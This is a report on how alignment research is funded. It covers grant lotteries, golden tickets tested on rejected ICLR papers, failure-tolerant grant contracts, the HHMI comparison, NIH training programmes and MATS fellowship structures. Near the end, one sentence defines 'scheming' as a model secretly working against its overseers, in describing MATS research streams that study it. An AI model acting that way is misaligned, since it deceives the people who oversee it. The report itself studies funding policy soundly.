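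In one of its schemes, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has reviewers screen the applications, then uses a random ballot to choose among those that pass. Applicants favour the ballot by about two to one. Scientists elsewhere tend to reject a purely random draw but accept one that follows peer review.

A draw appeals to unorthodox applicants because, once they have passed the check, they gain nothing by making their plans safer. However, the same reviewers usually do the checking, so an idea they misunderstand may never reach the draw. The threshold therefore matters a great deal. In the example, a minimum average of 5.7 would exclude the theory, as ranking did.

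A lottery also discards any information the scores contain about the proposals that pass, though it is unclear how much they contain. At the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, review rankings were barely better than chance at predicting which grants would lead to a highly cited paper, but at another funder the scores predicted citations moderately well. Stimulus money later let the heart institute fund 165 grants that would normally have missed the cut. Their citations per million dollars did not clearly differ from those of 458 grants that had qualified normally.

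Heyard and colleagues, who studied Swiss proposals, suggest a compromise in which the funder accepts the clear winners, rejects the clear losers and draws lots only among proposals so close to the funding line that their order is uncertain. This uses the scores where they are most informative, but it does little for a proposal that divides reviewers and whose average score falls well below the line.

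### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer secure funding for a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used golden tickets in its Villum Experiment since 2017, giving each reviewer one per round. Supporters of golden tickets argue that proposals only one reviewer believes in lose out when a panel averages its scores.

Such proposals seem to be fairly common. Wang found that in one Swiss competition, 53 of 239 rejected proposals received at least one reviewer's vote above the funding line. There is also some evidence that negative reviews influence funding decisions more than positive ones. Jerrim and Vries, whom Carson and colleagues cite, found that a single negative review cut a proposal's chance of funding from around 55 per cent to around 25 per cent. But the scientists in Carson and colleagues' own experiment gave very low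 and very high scores about equal weight, which suggests that scientists' preferences alone do not explain the imbalance.

American interest in golden tickets has grown quickly. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields of basic research, proposed trials in its 2027 budget request. A White House report also recommended them, and COSSA's *White House Issues ‘Golden Age of Science’ Report and 2028 Research Priorities* describes a pilot already under way in the NSF's technology directorate. In September 2026, the agency announced an office for metascience, the study of how science itself works. Stone (2026), in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, promised better measurement of how the agency evaluates research, but Zhang (2026), in *Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan*, reported doubts among scientists. The trials may also be poorly timed, because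 the same budget request would cut the agency's funding by 54 per cent, as Zhang (2026) had reported in April, and scientists under such pressure may be less willing to take risks.

Nobody has published a test of whether reviewers pick better research when they have golden tickets. Wang cites a study of the Villum Experiment, but it relied on interviews and surveys about how grantees perceived risk. The NSF's proposal includes no evaluation of results.

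### A test on 10,625 rejected papers

Wang tested the reasoning behind golden tickets with papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. ICLR publishes its reviewers' scores, even for papers it rejects, so Wang could follow what happened to those papers. The main analysis covers 10,625 rejected papers from 2017 to 2024, excluding 2020.

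Wang imagined that the conference had accepted a few more papers each year and compared several ways of choosing them:

- The next-best average rule takes the rejected papers with the highest average scores.
- The lone-supporter rule looks for a large gap between a paper's highest and second-highest scores. Wang adjusted this gap for the average score and the number of reviewers.
- The highest-score rule looks only at each paper's best review.
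- The disagreement rule takes the papers with the highest variance, whether the unusual reviewer loved the paper or hated it.

If the benchmark and the repeated experiment in the first table had already won, the theory would win next under the next-best average rule. The unfamiliar AI system would win under the lone-supporter rule, because one reviewer scored it four points higher than any other reviewer did.

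For each rule, Wang calculated a gain over a random draw:

gain = average citation percentile of the chosen papers − average percentile expected from a lottery.

A paper in the 80th percentile had more citations after two years than 80 per cent of that year's submissions. With extra places equal to 10 per cent of the papers accepted each year, the rules performed as follows:

| Rule | Gain over a lottery, in percentile points | 95 per cent interval |
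|---|---|---|
| Next-best average | 6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest score | 5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Disagreement | 1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| Lone supporter | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

Picks based on the next-best average scores beat those based on a lone supporter by 7.75 percentile points (interval 4.35 to 11.09). The gap was larger in the other periods Wang examined, reaching 12.15 points in one. The lone-supporter rule did about as well as chance.

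Papers with a very high score usually have a high average too, so the highest-score rule's results are weaker support for golden tickets than they appear. After Wang adjusted for the average, the highest score had no clear advantage over a lottery. Wang also compared pairs of rejected papers from the same year with the same average and number of reviewers, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who scored it above the level needed for acceptance. In the 698 pairs with citation records for both papers, that reviewer's support made a difference of only 0.17 percentile points, with an interval from −2.60 to 2.76.

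This is good evidence that a lone high score is not by itself a sign of overlooked quality. It is weaker evidence about real golden tickets, because ICLR reviewers could give high scores to as many papers as they liked, while a reviewer with a single ticket has to choose the proposal that deserves it most. That choice could draw on knowledge that scores don't capture. Some of the scores may also have been recorded after the reviewers discussed the papers, by which time an early enthusiast could have lowered their score.

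ICLR also differs from a grant competition in that its reviewers judge finished papers, with the results in front of them. If Gross and Bergstrom are right, dissenters have a harder time when reviewers have to guess what a study will find, so a lone supporter's view could be worth more in a funding panel. Wang's data cannot show whether it is. Still, machine-learning papers are much closer to alignment research than most of the biomedical evidence, and a funder that wants to use golden tickets should at least show that the proposals they select do better than those with the next-highest average scores.

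### What citations can miss

Wang found citation records for only 69.8 per cent of the rejected papers. The ranking of the rules stayed the same under three assumptions about the rest, but the best unorthodox work could still be among the missing papers.

Unusual research also tends to be cited late, which is why Azoulay and Greenblatt used long-run citations. Wang's main results count citations over two years. The three-year results also favour the next-best averages, but both periods are short for an idea that most of a field initially rejects.

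An average percentile can also hide a breakthrough. Suppose one rule picks ten papers, all in the 55th percentile, while another picks nine in the 45th and one in the 99th. The first rule has the higher average, 55 to 50.4, even if the one outstanding paper changes the field. Percentiles make this worse because they record only a paper's rank, so a paper with 20,000 citations may rank barely higher than one with 500. Golden tickets are meant to produce such rare successes, and Wang notes that the study did not establish how the rules perform at the very top.

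Citation counts also depend on the size of the audience. If 200 people publish on interpretability and ten on a new kind of AI system, an interpretability paper will probably receive far more citations than an equally good paper on the new system. Using citations to choose between approaches would therefore favor whichever one is already popular.

Faherty (2026) argues in *New Science's Report on the NSF* that science in general has no rigorous and widely accepted measure of the quality of its output, which makes most proposed funding reforms impossible to judge for now. Alignment funders could add other measures, such as whether independent teams adopt a method or whether it still works on the next generation of models. Both take time to assess, but they are closer to what the funders want.

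### Programme managers with discretion

Some funders let individuals decide instead of a panel. At ARPA-E, the energy agency, programme directors read the outside reviews and then choose projects themselves. Goldstein and Kearney, whose work Wang summarises, found that the directors favoured proposals that reviewers disagreed about or described as creative. The resulting projects did not perform significantly worse in the short term.

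This is the closest thing to evidence on how people use the power to overrule reviewers, and it is mildly encouraging. Unlike the scoring rules in Wang's test, a programme director can ask why reviewers disagree. A 3 from someone who found a mathematical error should count for more than a 3 from someone who finds the topic unfashionable. But nobody has shown what ARPA-E would have achieved with the same money under a lottery or a ranking by average score, which is the comparison that matters to a funder. Short-term performance may also be a poor guide to the value of research that takes many years to produce results.

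Several alignment funders already rely on staff judgement. At Coefficient Giving, one other person usually has to approve a grantmaker's choice, so an unusual proposal can't be rejected because of a panel's lukewarm average score. But the grantmaker's blind spots matter more, and an applicant whom both people misunderstand has no one else there to persuade.

### When reviewers share an approach

Averaging works well against errors that differ from one reviewer to the next. In the medical school experiment, scores still varied by about 1.7 points after Boudreau and colleagues had accounted for how generous each evaluator was and how strong each proposal was. If that variation is independent noise, averaging five reviewers' scores reduces it to about 0.8 points (1.7 divided by the square root of five), and averaging 20 would reduce it to below 0.4.

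Adding reviewers does not correct an error they all share. If interpretability researchers tend to score theoretical proposals one point too low because they do not understand them, a panel of 20 will still score them one point too low on average. The larger panel will also look more reliable, because average scores vary less between large panels than between small ones.

A lone high score may mean something different on such a panel. Suppose four reviewers work on interpretability and the fifth on theory, and only the fifth likes a theoretical proposal. The fifth may be the only one who understands it, or may be partial to theory. Wang could not investigate this because ICLR reviewers are anonymous and the data do not include their areas of expertise. A lone supporter may well be no better than chance in general but worth listening to when they are the panel's only specialist in the proposal's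 subject.

Adding more specialist reviewers seems a sensible first step, and the evidence gives some reason to think they would not approve proposals just for being in their own field. Specialists in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment were harsher than outsiders, and those in Carson and colleagues' experiment were more comfortable with disagreement. The NIH evidence of favouritism is still a reason for caution, especially since most people in a small field know one another. Hiding applicants' names at the first stage might help, although alignment specialists could often guess who had written a proposal.

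The alternatives to averaging still rely on people's judgment, so they do not remove the problem. A panel that misunderstands theory can exclude theoretical proposals before a lottery. If eight of ten reviewers work on interpretability and each has a golden ticket, most of the tickets will probably go to interpretability. A funder that wants tickets to protect neglected approaches would have to give more of them to people who work on those approaches.

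Funders could learn a lot by recording each reviewer's approach alongside the scores. They could then set aside a few grants in every round for rejected proposals, choosing some by next-best average, some by a single specialist's support (a "golden ticket") and some by lot. Judges who don't know how each project was chosen could later assess the results. One round would include too few grants to settle much, and even several rounds might reveal only large differences. If the specialists' picks did no better than the random ones, the funder would have little reason to keep giving out golden tickets.

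## Grant length, freedom and tolerance of failure

A researcher who has won a grant still has to decide how much of it to spend on ideas that may not work. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. Capecchi spent most of his effort on it anyway. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he had not had strong results before the grant came up for renewal. The method worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) suggests that the story may be unusual, because if incentives matter, many scientists in his position would have taken the reviewers' advice.

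### Why researchers need to survive an early failure

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, gives a mathematical version of this problem. A worker has two periods, and each ends in success or failure. The familiar method succeeds with a known chance, p₁. The new method has an unknown chance, p₂, and the only way to learn about it is to try it. Manso assumes that

expected p₂ before trying < p₁ < expected p₂ after one success.

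The new method therefore looks worse at first, but a success would show that it is the better of the two.

In an invented example, a researcher has five periods and in each can do safe work, which succeeds half the time, or try a new method. One in three new methods is good and succeeds nine times in ten, while the rest never succeed. The first attempt at a new method therefore has a 0.3 chance of success. If it succeeds, the researcher knows the method is good and keeps using it, with a 0.9 chance of success each time. If it fails, the method is almost certainly bad, and the researcher goes back to safe work.

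With five guaranteed periods, the expected number of successes is

safe work: 5 × 0.5 = 2.5

new work: 0.3 × (1 + 4 × 0.9) + 0.7 × (4 × 0.5) = 1.38 + 1.40 = 2.78.

Now suppose that the funder reviews the grant after the first period and stops paying anyone who has failed:

safe work: 0.5 × (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.5

new work: 0.3 × (1 + 4 × 0.9) = 1.38.

The new method is as promising as before, but a sensible researcher would no longer try it. Other rules give these results:

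| Rule | Safe work | New work |
|---|---|---|
| Five guaranteed periods | 2.50 | 2.78 |
| Failure in period one ends the funding | 1.50 | 1.38 |
| Failure in period one leaves two more periods of funding | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Two guaranteed periods only | 1.00 | 0.92 |

A funder could make new work worthwhile by promising only two more periods of money after a failure, or a better than 30 per cent chance of keeping the whole grant. Lengthening the grant does much less if an early failure still ends it, because new work would then be worthwhile only if the grant could run for at least twelve periods.

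The last row matches Manso's own formula for two periods. A new method is worth trying if its first chance of success is at least

p₁ − p₁d / (1 + d),

where d is the gap between its chance after a success and p₁. In the example, that comes to about 0.36, and the new method has only 0.3.

A guarantee would also protect a researcher who did no work, so Manso combines tolerance of early failure with a reward for later success. Under this contract, someone who fails first and succeeds later earns more than someone who does the reverse, although both have succeeded once. Paying well for early success would encourage researchers to stay with the familiar method. The funder also has to commit in advance, because after a failure it may well prefer to give the money to someone else, and a researcher who expects that will choose safe work.

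Manso adds that a team should try more new methods than a person working alone, because everyone can use what one member learns. By the same reasoning, a funder that cares about a whole field should probably want more new work than researchers would choose on their own.

An experiment gives the model some support. In Ederer and Manso's *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation*, volunteers ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. They could adjust the previous manager's choices or try something different, such as a new location. Those whose pay tolerated early failure and rewarded later success explored more and performed better than those on a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay. The task is very different from a research career, but in *Incentives for Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008), Manso includes academic tenure among the arrangements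 that protect people in the same way.

### The Howard Hughes comparison

The best-known test with real scientists concerns the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American non-profit that funds biomedical research. Azoulay and colleagues compared its investigator programme with the NIH's R01 grant. The two differ in several ways at once:

| | NIH R01 | HHMI investigator |
|---|---|---|
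| Length | Three to five years | Usually five years, typically renewed at least once |
| First review | As strict as any other | Lenient |
| After a failed renewal | Money stops | Two years of tapering support |
| Feedback | Comments on applications, of uneven quality | Advice from eminent scientists, plus annual meetings |
| What it funds | A particular project | A person, who may change projects |

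HHMI does seem to be lenient at the first review. It ended about 15 per cent of appointments then, and how much an investigator had published made no clear difference. At the second review it ended 28 per cent, and investigators with more publications were more likely to stay. This pattern is close to the contract that Manso recommends.

Because Azoulay and colleagues had no data on the runners-up, they compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who still needed NIH grants to run their laboratories. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from the highly cited papers the scientist had published as head of a laboratory, their NIH funding, and characteristics such as career age and type of laboratory. After dropping 49 people who had no good match, they gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled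 HHMI investigators and compared how each group's output changed.

The HHMI investigators published 39 per cent more papers than the comparison group, and 96 per cent more papers in the top 1 per cent by citations. They also had 35 per cent more flops, which Azoulay and colleagues define as papers that ranked below the scientist's least-cited earlier work. The keywords on their papers were slightly newer and overlapped less with those the investigators had used before the appointment.

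The HHMI investigators began to publish more than the other group only four or five years after their appointments. For the first three years, the two groups published at about the same rate. Azoulay and colleagues spoke to eight current and former investigators, some of whom had waited until their first renewal before branching out, despite the five-year guarantee and lenient review.

### Selection, money and prestige

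HHMI may simply have picked people who were about to do well. Before matching, its investigators averaged 8.5 papers in the top 1 per cent by citations, against 3.7 for the prize winners. Matching adjusts for differences that appear in the data, but HHMI's judges also read each candidate's plans and could assess them. The science blog Nintil notes that the statistical model explains only about 16 per cent of the variation in who received an appointment. It compares the problem to choosing fund managers by past returns, which don't separate luck from skill until the lucky managers' returns fall back to average. A simpler before-and-after comparison in the same study reduces the 96 per cent figure to a little over 40 per cent.

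Azoulay and colleagues reply that if the judges had only picked stars, the investigators would not have had more flops. This argument is weaker than it seems, because people who publish more papers usually have more bad ones too. Under the same matching methods, HHMI investigators have roughly 25 per cent more papers and 31 to 37 per cent more flops, so the share of their papers that flopped rose only a little. The change in keywords is better evidence that the investigators took up new topics, although the judges might also have been good at spotting people who were about to change direction.

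Money is another possible explanation. HHMI's research budgets were generous, and its investigators published no more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH funding. Extra money could also help pay for work on new topics, so the change in keywords is not enough to separate the effect of money from the effects of grant length, freedom and tolerance of failure.

The prestige of an HHMI appointment probably explains less. If it had made scientists' work more visible, papers they wrote before the appointment should also have gained citations, but a related study found only a very modest increase. The appointment may still have attracted better students. The 73 investigators trained 83 future winners of early-career prizes, while the 393 scientists in the comparison group trained 90.

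The comparison is fairly good evidence that some part of the HHMI package helps excellent scientists explore. The 96 per cent figure probably overstates the package's effect. The study also doesn't show which part matters, so a funder that copied only the five-year term might see a much smaller effect.

### Funding people rather than projects

Supporters of "people, not projects" often cite the HHMI study. They argue that a funder should choose a good researcher and let that person decide what to work on, because nobody can plan new research years ahead. In practice, most funders consider both the person and the project. NIH reviewers look at an applicant's record, and HHMI asks its investigators for a short research plan.

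The NIH has its own version for a small elite, the Director's Pioneer Award, which lasts five years. Nintil describes an evaluation that compared 35 winners with finalists, HHMI investigators and holders of ordinary grants. Outside experts rated the winners' best papers well above those of similar scientists with ordinary grants. However, ordinary grants costing the same amount would have produced about twice as many papers and usually more citations in total. The Pioneer Award might therefore suit a funder looking for a few outstanding results better than one that wants many useful ones.

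About 80 per cent of the finalists pursued at least part of their proposed research without the award, using other grants or no funding. For those scientists, the award would have paid partly for work that was going to happen anyway. The finalists had somewhat weaker records than the winners, so they are an imperfect comparison group.

Azoulay and colleagues doubted that HHMI's approach would be easy to expand, because it relies on eminent scientists' time and on exceptional recipients. One NIH institute has since tried something similar on a large scale. Its Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA) supports a scientist's whole programme of research, and the Department of Health and Human Services reports that these awards make up over 60 per cent of the institute's R01-type grants. According to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies, 86 per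 cent of the MIRAs up for renewal succeeded, compared with 45 per cent of R01s. For scientists who had won their first award early in their careers, the figures were 72 and 33 per cent. MIRA shows that a public funder can offer this kind of security to more than a small elite, although MIRAs and R01s may attract different scientists, and a higher renewal rate does not show that anyone took more risks.

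### What professors say they would do

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) separated the length and size of a grant from the rest of the HHMI package. They asked 4,175 professors at about 150 American universities to imagine receiving a grant with a randomly chosen size, between $100,000 and $2 million, and a randomly chosen length, between two and ten years. Each professor then picked from five options the two most important changes the grant would allow. The options included riskier projects, faster work and larger versions of current projects.

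Changing a grant's size or length by 15 to 30 per cent, about as much as real programmes vary, altered the chance that a professor would choose a given option by only one or two percentage points. Longer grants did make tenured professors more willing to take risks. Making a grant about 2.7 times as long (from three years to eight, for example) raised their chance of choosing riskier projects by roughly 10 percentage points more than it did for untenured professors. Across the whole sample, length had almost no effect on risk-taking.

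Larger grants encouraged professors to expand their existing projects. The evidence that larger grants discouraged new directions was weaker, and the HHMI investigators changed topics more despite having received a lot of money. Myers and Tham suggest that a small sum may be enough to try an idea, but that the specialised staff needed to develop it are hard to find.

Myers and Tham also measured how professors trade money against time. They assumed that a grant of amount A and duration D is worth

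value = α × A^γ × D^(1−γ),

where α varies from person to person and a higher γ means that money matters more relative to time. Their main estimate of γ was 0.77. With that figure, a professor offered $500,000 over three years would accept about $405,000 over six. At the average grant size in the survey, an extra year was worth roughly $57,000.

Professors whose research was expensive, or who could easily raise money elsewhere, cared less about extra time. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design probably matters more by changing who applies than by changing how the winners behave. They inferred this from the differences in professors' preferences, and did not observe anyone choosing between real grants.

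Only about 3 per cent of the professors contacted completed the survey, though the respondents resembled the others in funding and publications. A bigger problem is that people may not know what they would do with more time. The biologist Carl Bergstrom told Nature that he was unsure whether the small effects came from the survey's design or from scientists' attitudes to change. One explanation he offered is that changing a single grant leaves most of a scientist's other incentives unchanged. That would also help reconcile the survey with the HHMI study, since HHMI changed many of those incentives together.

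Evidence from publications partly supports the survey's finding on job security. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that American academics produced more novel and risky research after receiving tenure, but fewer highly cited papers. Taking more risks does not always lead to the breakthroughs that HHMI investigators seemed to achieve.

Evidence from real European Research Council (ERC) grants differs. *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025) compared applicants' papers before and after they applied. Winning a grant made early-career researchers' work more novel relative to that of unsuccessful applicants, but had no such effect on senior researchers. Part of the early-career difference arose because unsuccessful applicants moved away from highly novel research. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that these applicants learned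 from rejection that novelty is not rewarded.

The ERC result is fragile. An earlier version of the study, *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (2022), found the effect only in comparison with applicants who had reached the second stage. A reply defending the ERC in Science|Business also notes that the measure of novelty captures only unusual combinations of cited journals. Still, unlike one more grant in an imaginary scenario, a long and generous ERC grant may give a young scientist some of the security that tenure gives an older one.

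### Untenured researchers on short grants

Many alignment researchers outside the AI companies are less financially secure than the untenured professors in the survey. Those professors had salaries, and grants covered only about 16 per cent of the average respondent's pay, whereas a grant may be an independent alignment researcher's whole salary. Mike Lauer, who ran the NIH's external grants until 2025, criticises reliance on such "soft money" in Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants*, and a researcher without an employer has even less to fall back on.

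Alignment funders have often given researchers freedom without much security. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund awarded $35,000 to John Wentworth, an independent researcher, to test the idea that very different minds tend to settle on the same basic concepts. According to the fund's *May 2021* (2021), he had already produced a great deal of high-quality work, and the grant would let him produce more. Like HHMI, the fund was backing a person, but $35,000 does not support anyone for long. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* programme uses expert nomination, which resembles HHMI's way of finding candidates, but nomination does not protect researchers after a failed project either.

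Making alignment grants a little longer may change less than funders hope. Myers told Nature that performing well in the next year or two matters more to a professor whose contract comes up for renewal every year than whether a grant lasts five years or ten. An alignment researcher with a two-year grant may need results by month 15 to apply for the next one. If reviewers then penalise risk, as Azoulay and Greenblatt found at the NIH, the safest plan is to start with a project that is sure to produce a paper.

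Alignment has an advantage over biology because some of its experiments are quick. In Manso's model, whether new work is worthwhile depends on how many attempts fit into the funded time, however long each one takes. A researcher who can test an idea on a language model in three months has four attempts in a one-year grant, and in the example above, three guaranteed periods are enough to make new work worthwhile (1.54 successes against 1.50). A theorist who needs a year to find out whether an approach works has only two attempts in a two-year grant, and should choose safe work.

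Short grants could tilt the research agenda toward faster work, even if the funder has no preference between approaches. Evaluations and much of interpretability give quick results, while theory and safe-by-design systems usually take longer, so a funder that offers everyone 12 months probably gives researchers in the faster areas a better chance to explore. Nobody has measured this effect in alignment, and the faster areas may also attract people for other reasons.

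The systems that alignment researchers study change every few months, and a funder that had committed its whole budget for five years could not respond to a new kind of model or to a newcomer with a better idea. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), in *Designing Scientific Grants*, emphasise the benefits of paying in stages. Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V* goes further, arguing that a series of shorter grants with milestones can serve the same purpose as a long one. Even slow work can give reviewers something to assess. The Human Genome Project took more than a decade but produced intermediate results throughout, and a theorist can present failed approaches at a review.

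Nintil also describes a mathematical model in which a funder that wants breakthroughs should start many projects and quickly end the unpromising ones. Nintil objects that the model treats the supply of projects as fixed. If researchers know that the funder stops projects early, they will not propose ones that would look unpromising for the first two years. Staged payment avoids this only if a well-run experiment with a negative result counts as reaching the milestone. A funder that pays by milestone, as the UK AI Security Institute does, could write this condition into the grant agreement.

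A cheaper way to insure researchers is to promise further support after a failed renewal, like HHMI's two-year taper. Alignment funders sometimes support people whose money has run out. In April 2026, for example, Manifund listed bridge grants of $100,000 and $50,000 for an organisation called Lyptus Research. Such grants can save useful work, but researchers cannot count on them when choosing a project, so they do little to encourage risky work. A written promise of six months' salary after a failed renewal would affect that choice, and the funder would pay only if the renewal failed.

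Longer grants would also change who applies. Myers and Tham's model implies that cautious researchers value extra time more than bold ones do, so a long, modest grant meant to encourage risk-taking could attract people who dislike risk. Such a grant would also suit theorists, who need little beyond a salary, better than teams that must pay for computing power. A funder that wanted to support both might let applicants choose between more money and more time.

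## How fellowships shape careers and research topics

Researchers often take a fellowship before they have settled on a topic. Alignment fellowships typically last a few months and provide a stipend, a mentor and a project. The largest is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), an independent programme in Berkeley and London. Anthropic and OpenAI also run fellowships.

A fellowship can influence the research agenda through the people it admits and the topics they work on. The organisers choose the fellows, and each fellow joins a mentor, who usually suggests a first project within their own line of research. By the end, the fellow may have a draft paper, a reference and contacts in that area, which make it easier to get a job there. A few fellows later become mentors and may teach the same approach to newcomers.

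### The NIH's Vietnam-era training programme

The best evidence that early training has lasting effects comes from the NIH's Associate Training Program, which brought young doctors to the agency's campus for two or three years of research. During the Vietnam War the programme counted as military service, which led many doctors to apply who would not otherwise have considered research. Anthony Fauci, who later ran the NIH's infectious-disease institute, thought that without the programme he would probably have practised medicine in Manhattan.

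*Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) follows the careers of 3,075 men who applied for NIH training between 1965 and 1975, passed a first screening and interviewed on campus. Of these, 1,929 attended and 1,146 did not. Many of the non-attendees trained in research elsewhere, and the attendees spent only about six months longer in training overall, so the study mainly compares NIH training with ordinary training.

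The attendees had better records when they applied, so Azoulay and colleagues estimated each applicant's chance of attending, e, from his medical school, publications, honours and other recorded traits. They then weighted the applicants:

weight of an attendee = 1 / e

weight of a non-attendee = 1 / (1 − e).

A non-attendee who had an 80 per cent chance of attending counts five times, because people like him are scarce in the comparison group. An attendee with the same chance counts 1.25 times. For outcomes later in the career, the weights also adjust for the fact that some people left research early. The main estimates, from the 2021 revision of the study, are:

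| Outcome | Estimated effect of attending |
|---|---|
| First job in research | 17 percentage points more likely |
| Research job at the end of the career | 19 percentage points more likely |
| Publications over the career | 64% more |
| Trainees who later won an R01 grant | 62% more |
| Basic science articles | 120% more |
| "Translational" articles | 54% more |
| Clinical articles other than trials or translational work | 12% more, not clearly different from zero |

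Attendees had twice the odds of non-attendees of choosing a research job after training. Azoulay and colleagues describe them as twice as likely to do so, but the difference in probability was smaller. About 46 per cent of non-attendees started in research, compared with 63 per cent of attendees. That 17-point difference is still large for a programme that lasted two or three years.

The last three rows of the table cover only the doctors who published after their training. Translational research connects laboratory work with the treatment of patients, and the NIH encouraged it by putting laboratories and wards on the same floors. Azoulay and colleagues classified articles by their keywords, and argue that attendees kept doing translational research for the rest of their careers. In the 2019 version of the study, which measured each style of research as a share of a scientist's output, attendees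 clearly did more laboratory work in general, but the estimate for translational articles was imprecise.

Attendees could pass on what they had learned because American medical schools more than doubled their faculties between 1975 and 2005, and many attendees took senior posts there. Azoulay and colleagues think the NIH style became a model for training doctors as scientists. They rely on the historical record for this claim, because they counted the attendees' successful trainees and the trainees' grants but not what the trainees studied.

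The NIH programme had this influence even though it encouraged trainees to choose their own problems. Christian Anfinsen, a Nobel laureate who worked there, did not want trainees to be "servants" of their supervisors' research. A mentor can evidently influence a newcomer's work through methods and standards, without assigning a topic.

### How far the comparison supports a causal reading

As in the Howard Hughes comparison, the adjustment covers only recorded traits, so part of the estimated effect may reflect the interviewers' skill at spotting future scientists rather than the programme itself. Adjusting for the recorded traits cut the apparent effects on research output by a quarter to a half, so selection clearly mattered. Attendees had applied to an average of 3.9 NIH institutes, against 2.9 for non-attendees, which may mean that they were keener on research from the start. No record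 of the offers survives, so some non-attendees may have turned down a place.

The draft lottery could not settle the question as a natural experiment, because medical students had already deferred their service and having their number called did not predict attendance.

Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the interviewers were good at spotting talent. In 1979 the Texas legislature forced a medical school to admit 50 students it had rejected after interviews, and they did about as well as their classmates. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, believed his NIH interviewer had chosen him mainly for his knowledge of literature. The estimated effect was also at least as large among applicants who had published nothing, about whom the interviewers had little information.

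Interviewers also probably couldn't have picked people for the style of research they would do decades later, although applicants who already liked laboratory work may have interviewed better. The programme probably turned many doctors into researchers and influenced the kind of work they did, but the exact percentages are less reliable. Doctors who stayed for three years published 106 per cent more than non-attendees, while those who stayed for two published 49 per cent more. The extra training could explain this difference, but supervisors may instead have kept the most promising people.

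A ten-week alignment fellowship will probably have less effect on whether people become researchers. Many of the doctors would otherwise have gone into private practice, whereas 37 per cent of the fellows in MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort said they would have been doing alignment research anyway, mostly without a mentor. For these fellows, the programme is more likely to have changed the topic or quality of their work than their choice of field.

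### When the next grant is late

Training has little lasting effect on a field if the trainees have to leave soon afterwards. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) used university payrolls linked to tax records to study laboratories whose R01 grants were renewed but whose money came late. They compared staff in these laboratories with staff in similar ones that were paid on time. Over 20 per cent of the renewals between 2005 and 2018 arrived more than 30 days late.

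In laboratories that depended on a single R01 grant, a funding delay made workers 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of about 40 per cent. The rise was 6.1 points for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Most of the people who dropped out of American employment published less afterwards, and about half seem to have left the country. Workers who stayed employed in the United States earned 20 per cent less than similar people whose funding had continued.

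Professors kept their jobs, and laboratories with several R01s showed no effect on employment. The result for those laboratories is fairly convincing evidence that funding delays caused the effect elsewhere, because a general downturn in a field would probably have hurt them too. Delays of more than 90 days affected employment no more than shorter ones, which suggests that even a brief gap is enough to make people look for other jobs. One scientist told Tham and colleagues that by the time the money arrived, a technician had taken another job.

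Alignment fellows face a similar gap when a programme ends. Fellows in MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort were more likely to see funding as an obstacle to their careers at the end of the programme than at the start. MATS reduces the problem by offering funded extensions of six to 12 months, and reports that about 80 per cent of the fellows who applied in recent cohorts received one. An extension can also affect the research agenda, because a fellow who continues with the same mentor has more time to specialise in that mentor's approach. Fellows whose topics lack a funder may have to switch topics or leave.

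### Who chooses the mentors and the projects

*MATS mentor selection* describes a "chain of trust" in which MATS picks advisers, the advisers pick mentors, the mentors pick fellows, and the fellows often pick specific projects. MATS oversees each stage. It used this process for its winter 2024–25 cohort and planned to keep it almost unchanged for the following summer. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports that 115 people applied to be mentors for that summer's program and 57 mentors took part.

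The chain lets a small staff draw on expertise in many areas. However, an approach that no adviser understands could be excluded at the first link, before any fellow can choose it. Funders have some influence too. In MATS's earlier process, its executives chose the mentors. MATS said the number of places depended on how much money it raised, which depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about the mentors.

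How much freedom fellows have to choose their research depends on their stream, the group of fellows who work with a particular mentor or team. For its autumn 2026 programme, MATS advertises two streams on "scheming" (a model secretly working against its overseers). Fellows in these streams work in small teams on projects from the mentors' lists and should not expect to pursue their own ideas. A cybersecurity stream assigns the direction and leaves the tactics to the fellows. Redwood Research assigns projects by default but will listen to pitches, and one Google DeepMind mentor proposes about five projects and will consider others that match the mentor's interests.

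In the stream that Anthropic's researchers run, fellows hear project pitches and can make their own. They have about a week to try projects before submitting their preferences. Whoever pitched the chosen project normally becomes its main mentor and makes the main decisions about its milestones. Theory streams can be looser. In summer 2026, MATS offered one on the foundations of trust in AI in which the mentor and fellows aimed to choose a topic together by the second week.

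Fellows can therefore choose their topics, but mostly from a list someone else wrote. This is sensible for newcomers, who may not know which questions are tractable or already answered. It also means that the choice of mentors largely determines which topics fellows can work on.

The length of the programme further narrows the choice of research topics. MATS plans projects in its largest track, which covers experiments on AI models, to produce a paper, a set of tests or another concrete result by the end. This favours questions that researchers can answer in about ten weeks, much as short grants do.

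The number of mentors has grown faster than the number of fellows:

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | About 20 | About 3 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
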